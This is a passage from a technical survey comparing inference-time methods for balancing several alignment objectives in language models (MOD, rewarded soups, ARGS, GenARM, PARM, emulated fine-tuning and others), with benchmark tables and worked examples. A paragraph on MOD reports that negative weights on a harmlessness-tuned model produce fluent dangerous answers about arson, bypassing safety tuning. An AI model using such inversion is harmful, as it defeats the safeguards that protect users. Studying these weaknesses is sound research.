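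High values of λ degraded the output in other experiments. At λ = 0, Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023, gave steps for making a fake credit card. It refused at λ = 1 and λ = 10, but at λ = 10 its text was garbled. In another test, the team had tuned PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. It stopped adding claims at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

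### Averaging the models' weights instead

MOD runs every tuned model at each step of generation. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the tuned models' parameters in the proportions the user asks for, θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, and generates text with the single resulting model. The tuned models must share a starting point as well as an architecture.

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so it is not obvious that averaging weights should work. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses, which they tested by experiment. The first is that a soup scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of its ingredients' scores, and the second is that the soups together cover the trade-off front. Their explanation is that copies tuned from the same model stay close to one another, and that averaging the weights of nearby models approximates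 averaging their predictions. On image captioning, averaging predictions gave better results than averaging weights but took twice the computation.

They also tuned LLaMA-7B (2023) to summarise text using two reward models, and compared the soups with models trained separately on weighted rewards. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The soups scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the separately trained models, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186.

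Shi and colleagues proved that sometimes no soup is optimal. In their counterexample there are three answers, each rewarded by one of three objectives, and the reference model gives all three equal probability. The network has two layers, and averaging shrinks each model's contribution in both, so an objective with merging weight λᵢ adds λᵢ² to its answer's logit instead of λᵢ. For weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and adding the same constant t to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because merging weights must add up to one, a soup could match the ideal probabilities only if √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3) added up to one, but they add up to at least 1.39. Combining the logits directly gives the ideal probabilities of 23%, 32% and 45%, while the soup with the same weights gives 27%, 30% and 42% (worked example).

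The counterexample proves that soups can miss the optimum, though in this case by only a few percentage points. Shi and colleagues produced a larger failure with T5-Large. They reversed the signs of two sets of attention weights in the last two layers of one model, which left its behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel. Its soups with another model became noticeably worse, while MOD was unaffected. Ordinary tuning is unlikely to reverse signs like this, but the test confirms that a soup's performance depends on the weights of the models being combined, not just on their behaviour.

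*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that merging single-objective models often produces sharp trade-offs because separately trained models diverge. It instead trains each model on a mixture of objectives, weighted towards one, before merging the models. On Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B, this gave the best average performance and kept results on every objective close to those of a model trained for it alone. The experiments covered training on example answers but not reinforcement learning.

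### How well MOD works

Shi and colleagues ran their main comparisons on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They used reinforcement learning to tune a separate copy for each of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and scored the answers with reward models. MOD beat soups on every pair of objectives, but on harmlessness against humour it did worse than models retrained for each weight vector.

The paper's main result is a 12.8% gain over soups when all three objectives have equal weight. The last column of the table below is the average of the three scores. The single models' values in that column are worked examples, as is the whole row for a random choice.

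| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model alone | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness model alone | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour model alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| One of the three at random | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The 12.8% is the relative difference between scores of 0.44 and 0.39. Preference training leaves a reward's zero point arbitrary, so the percentage is arbitrary too. Adding 1 to every score would reduce it to 3.6%. Soups also did better than MOD at three of the ten mixed weightings, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

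At each of the ten mixed weightings in the table of results, the best single model has a higher weighted score than both MOD and the soup (worked example). With equal weights, for instance, the humour model alone has a higher average than either. MOD is designed to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, so this result does not contradict the derivation. Where the tuned models shift probabilities in opposite directions, their log-ratios partly cancel and the product stays close to the reference. The single models may score higher because they moved further from it. Shi and colleagues could not measure MOD's penalty directly, since always taking the top token does not define a policy to sample from. Letting the weights sum to more than one, with the reference model back in the formula, would strengthen the tilt away from the reference, but would risk the garbled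 text seen with DeRa.

Because MOD combines predictions, it can also use models of different sizes, which soups cannot. Shi and colleagues combined three models from the 2023 TÜLU 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for coding and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety (HH) and the other for general answer quality (Ultra). The weights below are in that order.

| | Reasoning | Maths | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
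|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
| HH model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Ultra model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD, 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| MOD, 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

With most of the weight on the coding model, MOD beat each individual model at both reasoning and coding. The paper reports gains of 7.9% to 33.3% over the coding model, the largest in maths, where both larger models still did better than MOD. At nearly equal weights, MOD did worse at coding than all three models. The derivation also fits this case less well because the 7B and 13B models started from different reference models, so the product of their distributions is a tilt of a blend of those reference models.

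MOD also works with negative weights. With models tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness, weights of 2 and −1 reward helpfulness and penalise harmlessness. As the harmlessness weight went from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and MOD gave fluent, dangerous answers to a question about arson. Soups produced meaningless text once the weight reached −2. Someone who can run both tuned models and read their probabilities can therefore get harmful answers without training a harmful model.

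### What MOD costs to run

MOD needs a model tuned for each objective, and all of them must run for every token. If the tuned models are small adapters on a shared base model, they take up less memory, but each still has to make its own prediction.

Like other methods that work on logits, MOD needs access to the models' probabilities and a shared vocabulary. Chawla and colleagues remove the need for a shared vocabulary by translating between vocabularies. They also save computation by mixing in the safety-tuned model's predictions only for the first few tokens, typically six, and then letting the served model finish alone. One maths model needed 20 mixed tokens, because with six it would start to refuse and then comply.

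### Training for the weights

The standard alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), trains a separate model for each weight vector, using the weighted reward. A variant called MODPO trains on comparisons for one objective and uses log-ratios from models already tuned for the others. Shi and colleagues showed that MODPO's ideal result is the same weighted product that MOD approximates, so retraining has no better target in theory. However, it can correct errors that appear when models are combined token by token. In Shi and colleagues' safety tests on Alpaca-7B, MODPO did slightly better than MOD.

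A single model can also learn to follow many weight vectors if its training prompts include the weights. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared an early version of this method with soups, using Tulu-7B and three pairs of opposing preferences, such as concise or thorough. Taking one preference from each pair gave eight combinations. The researchers trained one model on all eight, with the preferences stated in the prompt. For the soups, they tuned a model for each of the six preferences, then averaged the parameters of the three models that matched each combination.

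With GPT-4 as judge, the soups won 53% of direct comparisons against the single trained model, leaving out ties. With human judges, the single model won 56%. Jang and colleagues then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which doubled the combinations to 16. The soups needed only two new models, while the single model had to be retrained on everything. GPT-4 then preferred the soups 59% of the time. All these tests used the same 50 prompts that the team had used to choose a saved version of each model, so the scores may be too high for both methods.

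Newer single-model methods have done better. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model on eleven weight vectors for each pair of objectives. It compared methods by the area their fronts cover, where larger is better.

| | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all weights | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| A model for each weight vector | 6.8 | 9.0 |
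| Rewarded soups | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The single model also kept its trade-offs in the right order for weight vectors it had not seen in training, which weakens Jang and colleagues' argument that a trained model must see every combination. However, the baseline with separate models covered only five weight vectors, and a model trained for one vector should in principle serve it at least as well as a shared model does. The baseline's low score on humour and helpfulness probably reflects how well those training runs went. He and colleagues also use weights differently, as target scores. Their training penalises the model when its average scores differ from the weights, so a weight of 0.7 sets a target score of 0.7, and the result depends on the reward model's units.

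MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, states the weights in the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, it shifts towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst. This helps because no fixed schedule worked in every case. Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humour and helpfulness. On Llama 2 7B, MAESTRO's fronts covered the largest area on all three pairs of objectives tested. Changing only the prompt also let the model trace most of a front for a pair it had not been trained on.

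Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separately trained models. MOD would need the same two tuned models as the soups, so its training would also take an estimated 18.5 hours. When the objectives are known in advance, a single conditioned model therefore takes less compute to train than MOD. It also takes less compute to run, because each token needs only one model. MAESTRO was tested against five other methods but not MOD, so it is unclear which of the two gives better answers.

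Retraining is less flexible than MOD because whoever does it must be able to change the served model's parameters and must have all the reward models ready at the same time. MOD can use models that others have already tuned, and adding an objective requires only one more tuned model. The mixing weights then determine how much the new model counts, and the existing models stay unchanged.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) considers the compromise of training a small portfolio of models to cover the whole range of weight vectors. A fixed model's weighted reward changes in proportion to the weights. A model trained for a 50/50 balance therefore loses little when a user asks for 52/48, so users who want either balance can share it.

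## Scoring the next token of an unfinished answer

MOD and rewarded soups both need already-tuned copies of the model. Another option is to leave the served model unchanged and add a bonus to its logits at each step. This is difficult because a reward applies to a whole answer, while the model has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists. A rater can judge whether a finished apology sounds sincere, but can tell little from the opening words "I am". The bonus therefore has to reflect the reward that the finished answer is likely to get.

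### The exact rule

The tilted distribution gives every whole answer a probability, and this determines the probability of every next token. The chance of starting with a given piece of text is the total probability of all the answers that start that way. Under the tilt, this total is the served model's probability of writing the piece, times the average of exp(r/β) over the answers it would go on to write, divided by Z(x). When we compare candidates for the next token, everything they share cancels, which leaves

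π*(token | text so far) ∝ π(token | text so far) · exp(V / β)

V = β · log( average of exp(r(x, y) / β) over the served model's continuations )

The value function V gives the value of the text with the candidate token added. The rule is exact because, when we multiply the token probabilities over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and the result is the tilted distribution.

In this example, β is 1 and the served model starts with token A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A it writes a1 with probability 0.1 or a2 with probability 0.9, and after B it always writes b1. The exponentials of the three rewards are 8 for a1, 1 for a2 and 3 for b1. The average after A is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7, and after B it is 3. The exact rule therefore picks A with probability 1.7 / 4.7, or about 0.36. A is less likely than B even though the best answer starts with A, because the served model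 would rarely write a1 after A.

The value V also depends on β. When β is large, V is close to the average reward of the continuations, and as β shrinks, V approaches the best reward any continuation could reach.

A real model has too many continuations to average over, so every practical method estimates V or replaces it with something easier to compute.

### Using a whole-answer reward model on partial text

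The simplest substitute is to give the unfinished text to an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the served model's k likeliest next tokens and score each one as

score(token) = served model's score for the token + w · r(prompt, text so far + token)

The program then appends either the highest-scoring token or one sampled from the k candidates. The weight w corresponds to 1/β. Each step needs k reward calculations, although the reward model can reuse most of its computation from the previous step.

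Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, with k = 10 and w = 1.5. The average reward was 19.56% higher than when the model always chose the most likely token. But they measured this with the same reward model that had guided the text, and the percentage depends on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. GPT-4 rated the guided answer as better or equally good for 64.33% of 300 prompts. This counts ties as wins for ARGS, so two equally good methods would both score above 50%. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it.

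Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on whole answers can give partial text any score and still fit its training data perfectly. For example, it could score every finished answer correctly and every unfinished one as 0, in which case ARGS would have no effect until the last token. The theorem does not show that real reward models score partial text badly.

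Experiments suggest that they often do. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) compared ARGS with best-of-N on three language models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma3-4B, using two datasets and two reward models. ARGS had the lower average reward in all twelve combinations. With Vicuna-7B and one of the reward models, ARGS scored −11.97 and best-of-N scored −1.78. Best-of-N used much more computation, since it chose from 1,024 finished answers per prompt, but Kanai and colleagues also attribute the gap to using a whole-answer reward model to score single tokens.

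To address this, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on partial text. They cut the preferred and rejected answers to the same length and treat the start of the preferred answer as the better one. With enough data, the difference between the scores of two partial answers gives the probability that the first comes from the preferred answer. But those probabilities reflect the continuations in the dataset, and the served model may continue differently. Rashid and colleagues also proved that the resulting next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two tilted policies, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter. Sampling this way does not match any single tilted distribution, but in their tests it beat ARGS and did about as well as tuning the model.

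### Completing the answer, or predicting how it will end

A reward model built to score whole answers is more reliable when given a whole answer. *Transfer Q Star* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore completes the answer from each candidate token, scores each completed answer and uses the scores to choose the next token.

One completion gives a noisy estimate of the value. In the worked example, a single completion after A ends in a2 nine times out of ten, which makes A look worse than B, and in a1 the remaining time, which makes A look much better. Averaging over many completions would reduce the noise but take many times as much computation.

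In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) ran Transfer Q* with ten candidates per step. It took 130.5 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS, even with the shortcut of extending each candidate by only 20 tokens. Because of that shortcut, the reward model was often still scoring unfinished text.

Training a model to predict the value moves most of this computation to an earlier stage. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate model, which they call a prefix scorer, in one of two ways.

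- The served model writes answers and a reward model scores them. Every unfinished stage of an answer then has that answer's final reward as its training target. Because the training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average final reward.
- The target for an unfinished text is the average predicted value of the texts one token longer, weighted by the served model's probabilities. Only finished answers use the actual reward. This version can learn from answers that the served model did not write.

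Both versions estimate the plain average of the reward, whereas the exact rule uses the log of the average of exp(r/β). In the worked example, the plain averages are 0.21 after A and 1.10 after B, so controlled decoding picks A with probability 0.29 instead of 0.36. It undervalues A because it scores tokens as if the served model would finish the answer without guidance, but the guidance will continue and make a1 more likely. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one for whole answers.

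Plain averages are easier to combine across several objectives. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a developer can train one prefix scorer per objective and add up their predictions using any user's weights. The exact values do not add up this way, because calculating them requires taking the exponential before averaging.

Mudgal and colleagues also use the prefix scorer to choose between candidate blocks of text, as Son and colleagues' worst-case method does. On a small PaLM 2 model, choosing by blocks reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. The scorer also worked on a served model it had not been trained for. This transfer isn't guaranteed, because the value is an average over one model's continuations, and a model that continues differently has different values.

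### A reward that is a sum over tokens

Xu and colleagues avoid predicting the future separately by building the reward out of token scores. Their reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of an answer is the log-probability that π_r gives it:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y | x) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Each term is a next-token reward. One pass through π_r produces this reward for every token in the vocabulary, whereas ARGS has to score each candidate separately.

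Training uses ordinary comparisons between whole answers. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β_r · log π_r(y_w | x) − β_r · log π_r(y_l | x) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and β_r is a setting that fixes the scale. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β_r · log π_r as the reward. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, training took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for a standard reward model of the same size.

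Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability does not limit which preferences it can express. For any reward r, let π_r(y | x) be exp(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. Then log π_r equals r minus the log of that sum, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when we compare answers to the same prompt.

Substituting this reward into the tilt gives π(y | x) · π_r(y | x)^(1/β), rescaled over whole answers. To generate text, Xu and colleagues apply the same product to each token:

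next-token probability ∝ π(token | text so far) · π_r(token | text so far)^(1/β)

### The gap between tokens and whole answers

The theorem concerns whole answers, but the sampler rescales the probabilities at every token, which can give very different results. In the worked example, the exponentials of the rewards add up to 12, so an ideal π_r gives a1, a2 and b1 probabilities of 8/12, 1/12 and 3/12. It therefore gives A a probability of 9/12, or 0.75. The served model gives A and B equal probability, so the token-wise product also picks A with probability 0.75, about twice the exact 0.36.

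The reward model favours A because it would continue with a1 eight times out of nine, but the served model does so only once in ten. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalising gives a1 a probability of 0.47 after A, so the text often ends in a2, the worst answer.

| Worked example, β = 1 | a1 | a2 | b1 | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged served model | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
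| Exact tilt | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| Token-wise product | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.54 |

The token-wise product raises the average reward, but it moves so far from the served model that it does worse than no guidance once the KL penalty is subtracted. Controlled decoding accounts for what the served model will write next, so it comes close to the exact tilt here even though its value function is only approximate.

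The log-ratio between a perfectly tuned copy of the served model and the served model itself would close the gap, but computing it would require training that copy, which these methods are meant to avoid.

The example is deliberately extreme, and it assumes that π_r has learned the reward perfectly. How much the gap matters in real text has to be measured.

### How well GenARM works

Xu and colleagues first tested GenARM against other methods on LLaMA-7B, using 300 prompts and GPT-4 as judge. The table gives each method's score against LLaMA-7B tuned directly on the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

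| | Score against the tuned model | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer Q* | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.3 |

With 300 prompts, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points (worked example), so the test shows no clear difference between GenARM and the tuned model. The gap between GenARM and both ARGS and Transfer Q* is much too large to be chance. The test did not include controlled decoding as a baseline.

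A second test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide much larger models from the 2023 Tulu 2 family, which also includes versions tuned on the same kind of comparisons. With the 70-billion-parameter model, GenARM recovered more than 70% of the improvement from that tuning without tuning the large model itself. Improvement was measured by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of the untuned 7B model on 805 prompts.

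GenARM also beat best-of-16 at every size on that measure. When Xu and colleagues compared each method's answers with GPT-4's instead, GenARM still had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher length-corrected win rate, and even beat the tuned 70B model on it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, which the correction favours. In direct comparisons between the two methods, GenARM won on both measures.

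In this test, ARGS produced gibberish at its published weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4. Its answers still often broke down as they grew longer.

### One reward model per objective

With several objectives, GenARM trains a reward model for each and multiplies them together, with the user's weights in the exponents:

next-token probability ∝ π · π_r,1^(w₁/β) · π_r,2^(w₂/β) · …

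This resembles MOD, except that the served model's probabilities stay in the product and the other models can be much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used them to guide Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trade-offs between the two objectives were better than those from rewarded soups and similar to those from retraining a model for each weight vector. The same two reward models could also guide a 65-billion-parameter model.

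The exponents in this experiment are hard to interpret as weights, because equal exponents did not give the two objectives equal influence. Training fits β_r · log π_r to the Bradley-Terry reward, but the sampler uses log π_r without the β_r. Xu and colleagues set β_r to 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. If both models had fitted their data perfectly, a gap of 1 in the helpfulness reward would change log π_r by 2, while the same gap in the harmlessness reward would change it by 100 (worked example). The exponents also did not add up to one, since the exponent for harmlessness could go up to 5 and the one for helpfulness only to 1.

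### One reward model for every balance

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARM* that separately trained reward models may conflict when combined, and that all of them must run for every token. They instead train a single reward model that takes the weight vector as an input.

To do this, PARM modifies a standard low-rank adapter. Such an adapter leaves a large weight matrix θ₀ fixed and adds the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. PARM places a small square matrix between them:

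θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · W(w) · A

Here s is a constant, and a linear layer computes part of W from the user's weight vector w. In the main experiments, the adapter has a rank-4 part that is the same for all users and another rank-4 part that depends on w. An ordinary rank-4 adapter pairs each of the four columns of B with one row of A. The square matrix can pair every column with every row, so the user's weights can adjust 16 combinations.

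At each training step, PARM draws a random weight vector, computes GenARM's loss for every objective and adds up the losses using those weights. This differs somewhat from learning the weighted reward. Suppose 95% of raters find the first of two answers more helpful and 95% find the second one safer. At weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the weighted Bradley-Terry reward favours the first answer by 1.18. PARM's loss is lowest when it predicts a 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68% chance that the first answer wins, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.75 (worked example). In effect, PARM learns the choices of a group of raters in which 70% judge by helpfulness and 30% by safety.

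*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single reward model but changes how the user's weights enter it. It turns a description of each objective into a list of numbers and averages these lists using the weights. The adapter uses this average to compute a multiplier and an offset for each output of the layers it modifies. All objectives therefore share the same features, and the weights only strengthen, weaken or shift them. *UniARM* also adds a training term whose labels come from the weighted sum of the objectives' scores, so part of its training does aim at the weighted reward.

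Both papers tested their methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, using 7B reward models to guide Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-65B at eleven weight vectors. The table shows the area each front covers, and a larger area is better.

| | 7B, Lin and colleagues | 7B, UniARM paper | 65B, Lin and colleagues | 65B, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 68.5 | – | – |
| MOD | 90.0 | 88.7 | 96.6 | – |
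| GenARM | 99.3 | 97.7 | 114.8 | 111.7 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 109.0 | 121.7 | 120.9 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2 | – | 131.8 |

For the 65B model, MOD's entry is a variant in which tuned 7B models guide the larger one. The methods rank in the same order in every column, and the two papers' figures for the older methods differ by only a few percent. GenARM may have been at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues trained both of its reward models at β_r = 0.01, whereas Xu and colleagues had used 0.5 for helpfulness.

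Most of UniARM's advantage over PARM comes from the new adapter. UniARM's area on the 7B model was 123.5 without the extra training term, well above PARM's 109.0.

Both papers also report the average of the weighted scores over all the weight vectors, as evidence that the answers follow the user's weights. In Lin and colleagues' 7B test, PARM averaged 2.59 and GenARM 0.80. This is weak evidence, since a model that ignored the weights and always scored 3 on both objectives would average 3.00. GenARM's score also differed between the papers, with Xie and colleagues measuring 1.78 in nearly the same test. The plotted fronts are more informative. GenARM's outcomes cluster and leave gaps, while those of PARM and especially UniARM are spread more evenly, so a change in the weights is more likely to change the answer.

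A single reward model also saves time, but how much depends on its size relative to the model it guides. Lin and colleagues used a 1.1B reward model to guide Llama 2 7B on three objectives. PARM took 39.0 seconds to generate 512 tokens, about a fifth less than the 48.4 seconds GenARM took with its three reward models. When Xie and colleagues used 7B reward models to guide a 13B model, PARM and UniARM each took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while GenARM took 18.6.

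The served models in all these comparisons date from 2023. Neither paper's results show whether the gains carry over to current models, which have usually had much more preference training.

### Stating the preference in words

A weight vector covers only objectives chosen in advance. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a reward model that takes the preference as text, such as "expert and comprehensive".

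Chen and colleagues assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the user's preference affects only the weights. The features are log-ratios between a trained copy of Llama-3-8B and the original, and an extra layer turns the stated preference into weights. They first train the copy with all these weights fixed at 1. They then freeze the copy and train only the extra layer, using comparisons labelled with qualities such as helpfulness, humour, complexity and verbosity.

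At each step of the answer, PAD takes the served model's ten most likely next tokens, adds the weighted log-ratio to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. One reward model can therefore serve all users, and a new preference requires only a new description.

Chen and colleagues compared PAD with nine other methods on Llama-3-8B, including MOD, both kinds of soup and stating the preference in the prompt. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers beat the served model's ordinary ones on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PAD had the highest average win rate on one set of prompts, 84%, but its answers were aimed at only one quality at a time. The table shows the results when they were aimed at all three at once.

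| All three qualities at once | First prompt set | Second prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 78% | 69% |
| Preference stated in the prompt | 76% | 60% |
| MetaAligner, which rewrites finished answers | 71% | 72% |
| Personalized soups | 81% | 68% |
| MOD | 74% | 59% |

PAD is among the best methods in this comparison but not clearly ahead, and on the first set it barely beats a plain instruction. It did better when scored by separate reward models, averaging 0.85 on the first set against 0.74 for MOD and −0.09 for personalized soups. Chen and colleagues concede that reward models and GPT-4 sometimes disagreed.

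The more distinctive test used preferences absent from training. Chen and colleagues combined three new dimensions, such as expert or elementary, into eight preferences, and PAD beat prompting and MetaAligner on all of them. They also proved a limit on how much PAD can lose on a new preference. The limit is proportional to the length of the answer and to the distance between the new preference's weights and the nearest ones already covered. "Expert" and "informative" are fairly close to complexity and verbosity, which were in the training data, so the test is weaker evidence of how PAD would handle very different preferences.

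The same reward model also worked on four other language models without retraining. Average win rates over the unguided versions ranged from 75% for Mistral-7B to 85% for the chat version of Llama-3-8B. The exception was humour on Llama 2's chat model, where the reward model's score fell from 1.38 to 1.08, although GPT-4 still preferred the guided answers 56% of the time.

In Chen and colleagues' test, PAD roughly doubled generation time, from 120 to 256 seconds, and memory use, from 17 to 34 gigabytes. The reward model was as large as the served model, and the relative increases would be smaller with a larger served model.

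## Guiding a large model with a small one

A developer can tune a small model and apply the resulting change to the large served model, instead of tuning a copy of the large one. Developers have released many small models in both tuned and untuned versions, so this often requires no new training.

### Emulated fine-tuning

In emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues take the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities from a small pair of models and multiply a large untuned model's probabilities by it. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

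score(token) = log π_large(token) + log π_small,tuned(token) − log π_small,untuned(token)

All three models read the prompt and the text so far. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. If the answer so far is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in", the correct next token is "Paris", but an untuned model only continues text and may well give his birth year instead.

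| | Paris | Beijing | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Small untuned model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Small tuned model | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of small tuned to small untuned | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Large model times the ratio, rescaled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Tuning multiplied the probability of both cities by 1.9 and cut that of the year to a tenth. Applying the same factors to the large model makes Paris the most likely token. The small model gives Beijing four times the probability of Paris both before and after tuning, so this error cancels. Multiplying by the small tuned model's probabilities without dividing by the untuned model's would give Paris only 0.45 and Beijing 0.30.

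To handle several objectives, the developer tunes one small model for each and adds their log-ratios, weighted as the user chooses. Mitchell and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Changing the weights produced a smooth trade-off between the two, as judged by GPT-4. Guiding the untuned 70B model with the same two small models gave a better trade-off.

Their main test used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, three model families from 2023. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large untuned ones had 65, 70 and 180 billion. GPT-4 judged answers to 256 everyday prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, emulated fine-tuning scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy, but it improved helpfulness less. The reverse combination,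 which applies a large model's tuning to a small untuned model, improved helpfulness more than accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds knowledge, while larger-scale tuning mainly makes answers more helpful.

The figure of nearly 70% depends on how well GPT-4 spots errors. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowd workers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

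If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, two 7B guides add about 20% to the computation needed to run a 70B model (worked example). To speed up generation, Mitchell and colleagues have the small tuned model draft a block of tokens, and the two untuned models then check the whole block at once. Blocks of eight tokens raised speed on the Reddit questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. Drafting works well because the small tuned model's probabilities are already close to the combined ones for most tokens. The large model changes them substantially in only a few places, such as where the answer gives the number of calories in a cup of cauliflower.

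### Proxy-tuning

The same sum works with logits in place of log-probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this version proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They used the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and its untuned counterpart to guide the untuned 13B and 70B models.

At 70B, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned model and Meta's own chat version, averaged over five measures of instruction-following, maths, toxicity and truthfulness. But the untuned model was a very low baseline, scoring 3.7% on instruction-following, where the 7B chat model scored 82.5%. The 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the same average gap (worked example). The fairer comparison is with that small model, which the guided 70B model matched or beat on all five measures. In maths, for example, the guided model solved 32.0% of problems and the small model solved 23.0%.

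### Weak-to-strong search

Both methods change the probability of every token, so they need the large model's probabilities and a shared vocabulary. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the same log-ratio to choose between pieces of text that the large model has already written:

1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Have the large model write K continuations of each, every one L tokens long.
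3. Score each of the W × K texts by the small pair's log-ratio for the whole answer so far.
4. Keep the W highest-scoring texts and repeat from step 2 until they are complete.
5. Return the complete answer with the highest log-ratio.

The small models receive plain text and tokenize it themselves, so the vocabularies need not match. The large model only has to supply samples, so the method also works on commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. It needs no explicit KL penalty, because the large model generates all the text and a small number of samples limits how far selection can move the output from that model's distribution. With W = 1 and chunks as long as the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-N.

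The log-ratio is better suited to unfinished text than an ordinary reward model is. For a perfectly tuned pair,

β · log-ratio(text so far) = V(text so far) − V(prompt)

where V is the value function from the previous section, calculated over the small untuned model's continuations. The log-ratio therefore already reflects how the answer is likely to end, if the small model were to finish it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and the win rates are corrected for answer length. The guide in the table is Zephyr-7B paired with its untuned version. Zephyr-7B alone has a win rate of 13.2%.

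| Served model | Unguided | Emulated fine-tuning | Best-of-N by log-ratio | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
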